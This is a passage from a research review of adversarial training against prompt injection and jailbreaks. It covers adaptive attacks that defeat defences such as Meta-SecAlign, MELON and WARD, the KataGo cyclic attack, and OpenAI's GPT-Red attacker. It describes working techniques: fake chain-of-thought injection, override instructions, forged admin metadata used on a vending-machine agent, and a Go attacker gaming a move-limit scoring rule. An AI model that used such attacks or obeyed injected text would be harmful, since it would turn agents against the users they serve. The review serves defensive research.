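- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacker on the defended system's responses. The attacker read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, then made five attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each test case.
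- **Search** uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite promising earlier attempts. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

Two of the defences only change the agent's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time on most models. The next table gives some of these results by model. The last column shows the median number of queries before the first success, excluding failed searches.

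| Model | Added defence | Static attack (%) | Search (%) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35 | 100 | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | None | 5 | 96 | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1 | 99 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0 | 47 | 73.5 |
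| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt sandwiching | 0 | 69 | 38 |

The 1% comes from adding spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Spotlighting barely helped Gemini, so most of the apparent protection came from the training. The training cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search attack's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

GPT-5 Mini was the main exception to the near-total failures. Nasr and colleagues believe running several searches in parallel would also break it in most cases, but they did not test this. The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without an added defence, so a static test would have shown no difference between the defences added to it.

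Knowing how the defence works can also help the attacker. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as caused by planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that had no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker had the paper and the implementation, it soon found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

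The human contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because it counts the best result from many people against a single search run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the crowd's strength therefore seems to come from many people trying different ideas.

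### Was any of the twelve co-trained?

Three of the 12 defences train the protected model itself: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Their training attacks come from hand-written rules and optimisation procedures, not from an attacker that keeps learning as the defender changes. The reinforcement-learning attacker broke Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request and StruQ in every case tested. Several other defences are separate detectors, most of them small classifiers trained on fixed collections of harmless and hostile text.

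*DataSentinel* (2025), a detector for prompt injection, comes closest to co-training. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector flags the data as containing instructions. Training alternates between finding injections that the current detector misses and updating the detector to catch them.

Nasr and colleagues bypassed DataSentinel in every case. Their attacker did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. It succeeded by presenting its own task as a variation on the user's task. The protected model then performed the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model would.

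This shows that alternating updates don't guarantee robustness. But DataSentinel's training attacks come from an optimiser that changes only part of the planted text, whereas the attackers in most co-training systems are language models that can learn new strategies. None of the 12 defences was trained against a language model attacker that could do this. Nasr and colleagues also note that, for image classifiers, optimising attacks inside the training loop produced real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

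The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust static tests of co-trained defenders, but it doesn't show that those defenders would fail as badly. Attack success rates against CoDeL's defender, for example, were two to three times higher on adaptive suites than on AgentDojo, a far smaller increase than for Meta-SecAlign.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a defender exposed. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and about 92% over 500. The attacker needs 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance. Cutting the success rate to 0.05% raises that number to 1,386.

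Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. Uneven difficulty across cases lowers it. For example, if attacks can only work on 5% of cases, more attempts can't raise the success rate per case above 5%. Sending nearly identical prompts also lowers the result, because a slight variation on a failed prompt will probably fail too.

An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than one that makes independent attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested this with 21 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model leak a secret, approve something it shouldn't or break another rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers everything from earlier rounds. The defender starts each round afresh, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation. Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests overall. The table shows the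 share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

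Across all three defenders, attackers won 3 of the 945 contests in the first round. At that rate, attackers making 15 independent attempts would win about 4.7% of contests, but they won 11.4%. Three wins are too few to estimate the starting rate well, so a separate experiment gives better evidence of whether adapting helps. With 15 attempts each, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, which arguably isn't a failure by the defender. Excluding those two still leaves 11 wins to none.

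Memory can help the defender as well. In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier attempts and 31.5% when it did. A test that uses a single continuous conversation may therefore underestimate an attacker who can start over.

The averages also hide specific weaknesses. In a larger follow-up on selected scenarios, Opus leaked a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a paper because of forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60, while Opus never did. An attacker who knows which scenario works best against a given model can succeed far more often than the average suggests.

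Results also depend on the choice of attacker, so a single outside attacker is a weak test even if it adapts. When Opus defended, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.9% of contests and another copy of Opus succeeded in 14.3%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful prompts as the best one alone, though they had three times as many contests.

### A static attack can be enough if it is new

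*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses pop-ups on copies of ten real websites as its attacks. Each pop-up makes an ordinary request, such as asking the user to sign in again, but its button leads to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a harmful download. The screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. The benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 180 pages for computer-use agents, which see only screenshots, and 180 for browser-use agents, which also get a list of each page's clickable elements.

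An attack succeeds if the agent types into the fake sign-in form, grants the permission or requests the file before the defence intervenes. The adaptive attacker receives a description of the defence and feedback from each attempt. It can reword the pop-up and change the background, and it has at most ten attempts per page. Zhang and colleagues then run the chosen page three more times to measure how often the attack succeeds.

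On average, the adapted attacks succeeded 92.0% of the time across 11 defence set-ups for browser-use agents and 91.9% across 10 for computer-use agents. But the original attacks already succeeded about 81% and 78% of the time, because most of the defences barely affected them. Adaptation mattered mainly against the few defences that had stopped some of the original attacks. Against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, the success rate on browser-use agents rose from 15.9% for the original attacks to 80.6% for the adapted ones. SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because nearly all of its original alarms came from a visual-complexity check that was reacting to plain borders in the screenshots.

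One of the defences, the guard model from *WARD* (2026), was co-trained with an attacker that keeps a memory. *WARD* reports that the guard is robust to adaptive attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with the larger of two WARD models in place.

| Attack | Browser-use agent (%) | Computer-use agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark, openly malicious pop-ups | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdaptiveVPI, original pages | 87.0 | 91.5 |
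| AdaptiveVPI, adapted pages | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| AdaptiveVPI, original pages with no defence | 89.3 | 92.0 |

WARD stopped every attack on the older benchmark but gave almost no protection against pop-ups that hid their purpose. This is direct evidence that a co-trained defender can fail when an attack differs from those it trained on. The agents all used one 8-billion-parameter model that was easy to fool, so attacks may succeed less often against stronger agents, but that doesn't explain why WARD raised so few alarms.

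When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WARD on the new pages, the original attacks stopped working entirely. But WARD also flagged many harmless pop-ups with the same design, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser-use agents and 38.9% for computer-use agents. It had probably learned to recognise the pop-ups' design more than the danger.

### PIPETTE: better results from a single round

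PIPETTE trains tool-using agents against indirect prompt injection. An attacker first trains against the frozen original agent, and the agent then trains on the successful attacks. PIPETTE runs only one such round, so it is adversarial training but not co-training.

The attacker earns a bonus for successful attacks that use new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack misleads the agent, and the system condenses these descriptions into a smaller dictionary of recurring strategies. Another model rates from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explains a new attack. A successful attack rated 0.2 earns a bonus of 0.8, while a failed attack earns none. Rewording an attack without changing its strategy therefore earns little bonus.

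The agent learns to check each tool result for instructions and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It earns reward for finishing the task without following the injection. It also receives a score for each token y_j it produces:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid H,\,z^{+},\,y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j\mid H,\,z^{-},\,y_{<j})}$$

H is everything the agent π has seen so far, including the injection, and y_{<j} is what it has already written in this step. z⁺ is an added instruction to ignore the injection, and z⁻ is an instruction to obey it. The score is positive if the token is more likely under z⁺ than under z⁻. Scoring each token shows which parts of the response helped or hurt, which a single reward for the whole task cannot do.

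He and colleagues also found that an attacker's success during training poorly predicts how much it helps the defender. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, an earlier attacker called PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the training tasks, while another called RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the defender still failed in 47.5% of cases under the strongest of three unseen attacks. It failed in 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 20.0% after training on those from PIPETTE's attacker. This is probably because PISmith reused a few strategies across many tasks.

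The next table shows the full method's results against two iterative-adaptive searches, TAP and a genetic search that follows the method of Nasr and colleagues. Each search could make about 250 attempts per test case. None of the user tasks or attack goals in the 40 test cases appeared in training.

| Model | Defence | TAP (%) | Genetic search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 |
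| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 |

(SecOPD is another training-based defence.) The results for Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B are the most informative because the same searches often broke those models before training. The agents also remained useful. Without attacks, the Qwen agent completed 92.8% of tasks, down from 93.8% before training.

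There are still reasons for caution. With only 40 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that Nasr and colleagues used. Its instructions also didn't mention PIPETTE, so the test was iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive. The MELON result shows how much knowledge of the defence can matter.

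He et al. acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. They also warn that a second round might fail because the attacker would rarely succeed and so have little to learn from. PIPETTE is a useful baseline for co-training papers, since a defender trained in several rounds should do better than one trained once on varied attacks.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

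Arguably, no system withstands unlimited search, so a defence is still useful if it makes attacks harder. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, although the search still usually succeeded. In one MELON challenge in the human contest, the share of submissions that worked against a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. This added difficulty could deter casual attackers and give a developer more time to notice an attack.

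Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks, but they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way cryptography does if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it. By that standard, an increase from 14 queries to 37 hardly matters.

Making attacks more expensive to find also helps less if attackers can reuse them. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents. An attacker spends an average of $20 to find one working attack at a success rate of 0.5%, and $200 at 0.05%. If the $200 attack works on two thirds of 1,000 other users, the search costs about 30 cents per victim.

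Reuse on this scale is plausible. Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful contests, which worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. Pages from AdaptiveVPI that had beaten the original agent transferred much better, succeeding on average between 84% and 95% of the time against agents built on two other models.

Making attacks harder to find therefore helps most when the developer can limit attempts, spot suspicious accounts and block a working attack soon after its first use. It helps less for models that anyone can download, because attackers can search for attacks in private. It also helps less against many prompt injections, because an attacker can test them on their own copy of an agent before planting them where other people's agents will read them.

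### What a co-training paper should report

Readers can check a claim of robustness only if the paper reports:

- which attackers it used after training, including at least one fresh attacker from outside the co-training run, and what each knew about the defence;
- the number of test cases and how the success rate grows with the number of attempts;
- how often the same attackers beat the original model and a defender trained for equally long on fixed but varied attacks;
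- results from a judge that took no part in training, with some decisions checked by hand;
- how often the defender completes ordinary tasks and refuses harmless requests, with the same settings as in the attack tests;
- the variation between separate training runs; and
- where others can get the frozen defender, or query it, to attack it themselves.

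## Nine rounds of attack and defence in the game of Go

Few co-training studies attack the finished defender with a fresh attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) did so in Go, after nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The defender was a version of KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo plays better with more search steps per move, but they take more computing power.

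### Why Go should be easy to defend

KataGo plays far better than people. In July 2026 South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it in one game, but he started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and won by only 4.5. KataGo also had just 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

An attacker in Go has at most 362 options each turn (the 361 points of the board, or a pass), whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. The rules determine the winner, so the attacker has no judge model to fool. Go also has no equivalent of over-refusal, because a Go program gains nothing by playing worse against ordinary opponents.

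One attacker learned to exploit the way long games were scored. To save computing power, Tseng and colleagues stopped long training games at a move limit and scored the board as it stood. The attacker dragged games out until 59% of them reached the limit. Counting these games as losses for the attacker cut the share to 22%, and a penalty harsher than any ordinary loss cut it to zero.

### The cyclic attack

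In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo passes up many chances to save the ring and still rates itself as winning long after the position is lost.

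Some of the same researchers found this attack in 2022 by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Yet the attacker loses to amateur Go players.

People can learn to defend against the attack easily, usually by capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would find the right defence almost every time. Amateurs can also carry out the attack, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team.

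Tseng and colleagues trained their new attackers in much the same way as the original. Each attacker plays a frozen defender and learns only from its own moves. It has no access to the defender's parameters, but it can query the defender's network to predict replies. Training usually starts against a defender that searches very little, and the defender's search increases as the attacker begins to win.

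### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer first tried a simple defence, starting some of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total when the defence began in December 2022, and later a few tenths of a per cent. The hardened program stopped losing to the original attacker, but further training against the hardened program raised that attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. The attacker's further training used 8% as much computing power as the defender's training.

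The table shows how attackers did against successive versions of KataGo. All but the first version had trained on such positions.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65 |
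| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75 |
| May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56 |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly offers two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. A human player would not offer the stones.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December version. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 cyclic attacker further, for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100, an older graphics processor. The attacker learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won most games even when KataGo searched heavily.

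The cyclic attackers' win rates rose from 47% to 75% over this period, but the attackers had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rates don't show whether KataGo became easier to beat. There is some evidence that the defence helped. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same inner shape every time, which suggests that fewer variants still worked.

### Nine rounds of training

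Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a defender could outlast the supply of new attacks if it kept training on them. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two steps:

1. Freeze the attacker and train the defender. The defender plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
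2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search, or when it reaches its computing budget.

The 18% was a compromise because, in early experiments, training more on the attacker's games often made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, while training much less on them slowed its progress against the attack. The final defender was slightly weaker than the original network, which won 66% of games between them at 4,096 search steps. The defender's estimated rating of 5,017 was still far above the human record of 3,877.

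The attackers' stopping rule was less consistent in practice. In rounds five to eight, attackers trained only against defenders that used at most 64 search steps per move, because training against stronger ones took too much compute. Several of these attackers did poorly against defenders that searched more. The later defenders therefore trained against some rather weak opponents, and Tseng and colleagues are unsure how much this training helped.

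Every defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 search steps against the attacker it trained against, although few reached 100%. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers. These results alone would make the method look successful.

### Attacking the final defender

The ninth attacker then trained against the ninth defender, and no defender trained in response. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had not trained against the earlier defenders. One, the fresh attacker, started from an early, non-cyclic version of the original attacker, which could beat KataGo only when KataGo used a single search step. The other started from the finished cyclic attacker. The last column compares each attacker's total training compute with the defender's.

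| Attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's compute (% of defender's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Fresh attacker | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
| Retrained original attacker | 512 | 91 | 9 |
| Retrained original attacker | 4,096 | 5 | 9 |

The fresh attacker found its own form of the cyclic attack. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while the defender builds a long ring joined by normally secure links. The attacker then threatens one of the links. The defender protects that link instead of capturing a nearby stone, and loses the whole ring on the next move.

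More search gave the defender substantial protection against this attacker, cutting the attacker's win rate to 4%. By comparison, the original attacker had still won 97% of games against the untrained KataGo at 4,096 steps. Even against this attacker, the protection was incomplete, because someone who could play 20 independent games would have about a 56% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰).

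The ninth attacker exposed a much larger weakness, beating the defender in 42% of games even at 65,536 steps per move. The fresh attacker's 4% win rate reflected the limits of its own training as much as the defender's strength, because it had stopped improving well before it found an attack this effective. A fresh attacker is usually a harder test than the co-trained one, but here the co-trained attacker was stronger at high levels of search, so a developer should use both.

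It is also hard to tell when an attacker has finished learning. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo playing with heavy search. The fresh attacker might have done the same with more training, or it might have stayed at 4%.

### The defender remembered but did not generalise

The defender's training data included the games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helps explain why each defender could still beat the older attackers. Each attacker's training data replaced its predecessor's, yet the attackers could also generally beat earlier defenders. The contest therefore didn't cycle, as alternating training can.

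The defender lost because it failed to generalise to new attacks, not because it had forgotten old ones. All nine attackers used the cyclic attack, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. The second attacker built a very large inner group. The seventh and eighth built inner groups that involved *ko*, a situation in which the players could keep recapturing single stones. The ninth settled on a small diamond. A person who knows how to beat one version can beat them all, but each was new enough to defeat the defender.

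Replaying more old games would probably not have solved this. There are a very large number of ways to build a ring, and each attacker settled on one or two that worked because its training did not reward variety. The defender therefore saw only a few of them in nine rounds. Cyclic positions are also rare when KataGo plays itself, so ordinary training added few other examples.

The ninth attacker also won 36% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 steps, without having trained against it. Both defenders were vulnerable to the same strategy, even though the December 2023 version had trained on hand-made positions and the nine-round defender had trained by playing the attackers.

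### The cost of finding attacks

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Tseng and colleagues think a poor choice of practice opponents wasted about 420 GPU-days in round four, but without those the ratio would still be about 17 to 1.

A developer spends nearly all the money on finding attacks, because defending against a known one is cheap. An outsider also has to pay to find an attack but needs only one that works, while the developer must find enough that defending against them also protects against the rest.

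Attackers still had the advantage, but the figures of 26% and 5% overstate it because they count KataGo's original training as part of the defence. Of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 went to that original training, which made KataGo good at Go but was not meant to make it robust. The remaining 6,615 went to the defence itself, including the attackers that the defender trained against. The ninth attacker and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, slightly more than the defence. The fresh attacker took 1,401, about a fifth as much as the defence.

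### A different network, and KataGo since 2024

One possible explanation was that KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might be poor at recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

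The original cyclic attacker beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 search steps, despite never having trained against it. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 steps. The convolutional design was therefore not the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that only plays itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides share. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

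KataGo has since made the same change. It released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and began using them to generate training games soon afterwards, and its training site now lists a transformer as its strongest network. Tseng and colleagues tested versions only up to May 2024, so their results can't show how robust the new models are. Their own transformer was also trained with much less compute than KataGo's main run and had no training against the cyclic attack. Their experiment is still a reason to test the new models.

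The weakness may still be there. In an August 2026 livestream, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said people can now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately foolish, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said researchers first found the method by pitting a very weak AI against strong ones, which sounds like the cyclic attack. But the news report doesn't name the attack or the version of the program, so it is weak evidence about current KataGo models.

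### Proposed remedies

Defending against known attacks takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of them might make a Go program fully robust. This would require finding attacks with less compute. One option is latent adversarial training, which changes the numbers inside the defender's network directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves with the same effect. This could cover many more weaknesses with the same compute. However, some of those internal changes may not correspond to any real position, and the defender would still have to generalise from the changes it trained on.

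They also suggest training methods that look for an equilibrium, such as policy-space response oracles (a population method based on double oracle) and the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. These methods might discover strategies like the cyclic attack during ordinary training. But a population method must still search for each new opponent, which was the compute-intensive part of the nine-round experiment.

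A third proposal is to keep updating the defender after release, while attackers are still learning how to beat it. Attackers' win rates fell quickly after KataGo's February 2024 update, which shows that this can work against attacks the developer has seen. Updating helps less when anyone can download the program, as with KataGo.

### Does the result carry over to language models?

Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. If a superhuman program can't learn to recognise one class of attack in a game with fixed rules, a language model has a harder task, because it faces far more possible inputs and trains on the scores of an imperfect judge. Language models have already failed in a similar way. For example, the WARD guard model missed most pop-ups that hid their purpose.

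There are also reasons to expect language models to do better. KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, where rings are rare, while a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of fraud and manipulation. It may therefore recognise a new version of a familiar trick more easily. The Go defender also had only about 47 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models in many co-training experiments.

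The training differed too. Each Go attacker started from the previous one and got no reward for trying something new, and the attacker and defender took turns training for only nine rounds. Some language-model attackers start with examples of many techniques or earn extra reward for variety, as in DACE. A Go program must also move every turn, and one blunder can lose the game, whereas an agent can stop and ask the user before doing something risky.

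The closest comparison is CoER's tool-using agent, which held up when its developers resumed training an attacker against it. But that attacker rarely succeeded, so it had little to learn from. The ninth Go attacker trained for about 1,000 GPU-days and had early wins to learn from because it began against a defender that used only four search steps per move. There is no equally simple way to weaken a language model's defences, but an attacker could practise first on smaller or earlier versions of the defender. A test that allowed this would be closer to the one that KataGo failed.

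## GPT-Red: co-training at the scale of a production model

OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack by practising on earlier GPT models, and OpenAI then used it to harden a new one, GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red grew out of an attacker OpenAI built for a web browser in 2025.

### The Atlas attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against this agent. This attacker model could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the agent on it and returned the agent's actions and reasoning. It could revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version.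 Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hoped this access would keep its attacker ahead of them.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead. Most earlier automated attackers caused simpler failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. This one could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

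When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that still worked. By December 2025 the company had released a hardened agent to all Atlas users. The post gives no attack success rates and doesn't make clear whether the attacker kept training against each hardened agent, as it would in co-training.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, trains an attacker and a varied group of defenders together. Wallace and colleagues call this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. Each iteration follows these steps:

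1. Pick a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. Choose where the attack will appear, usually in a tool's output, and give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete files or send a secret key to an outside server.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and then submit one final attack.
4. Check that the final attack respects the threat model, and give it zero reward if it doesn't.
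5. Insert the attack at the chosen place and run the defender from that point.
6. Score the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted and finished the user's task.
7. Update both models with reinforcement learning.

For step 3, the attacker has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. The attacker saves a draft in a file, submits it, and gets results that can include the defender's actions, its token probabilities and feedback from judge models. It can then edit the file or write a script that tests many variants at once. In one case, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and testing which group contained it.

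In an experiment with a frozen attacker, revising an attack after each response succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of queries.

The results of these trial runs don't count towards the reward. An attack that worked once by luck may fail in step 5, so the attacker benefits from finding reliable attacks.

OpenAI adapted most of the training tasks from ones it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. The attacker might edit a web page, an email, a calendar entry or a file in a coding project. In some tasks it has an image generator and can submit only a picture, such as a forged receipt showing a malicious web address.

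The training also includes jailbreaks, which a judge scores by how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. Two filters limit reward hacking. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its first attacks told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so the defender mistakes the planted instructions for its own conclusions. OpenAI calls this a fake chain-of-thought attack.

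### What the controlled experiments found

Wallace and colleagues studied the training method in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, in which someone writes a chat message to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and the user tries to get it. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusal training, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model.

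The first experiment compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen model that wrote attacks without testing them, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the co-trained attacker gained robustness fastest and ended up the most robust.

This result supports training the attacker, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to keep changing. Neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack, so the experiment doesn't include an attacker that was trained first and then frozen. AgentSafeEvo made a similar comparison, and updating the attacker helped more on some tests than on others. The choice of test may also favour the co-trained attacker, because the score is an average over direct-injection tests, and five of the six that the paper describes consist of attacks from OpenAI's own automated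 attackers.

During co-training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Both models seem to have improved over time, although cycling through old strategies would produce the same pattern. When the team paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. The defender's robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily.

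The team also trained attackers without updating the defender. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained with and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. This agrees with Tava's finding that an attacker's range of strategies narrowed sooner against a frozen defender, but Wallace and colleagues don't publish the data behind their result.

Training against many defenders reduced strategy collapse in early experiments, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. To illustrate why, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that beat each defender and replayed them against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

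That illustration doesn't include a single-defender run for comparison, so it doesn't show how much variety the extra defenders added. It does suggest that an attacker can learn varied attacks against defenders that never change, provided there are enough different defenders. Having many defenders may therefore matter as much as updating them.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

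Part of this gap comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did even better with the same number of tests, so its training helped too.

Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average success rate. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran instead counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, and by that measure people broke every scenario. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

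GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is only one system, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent even with incomplete information about the agent's design.

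### Using the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6

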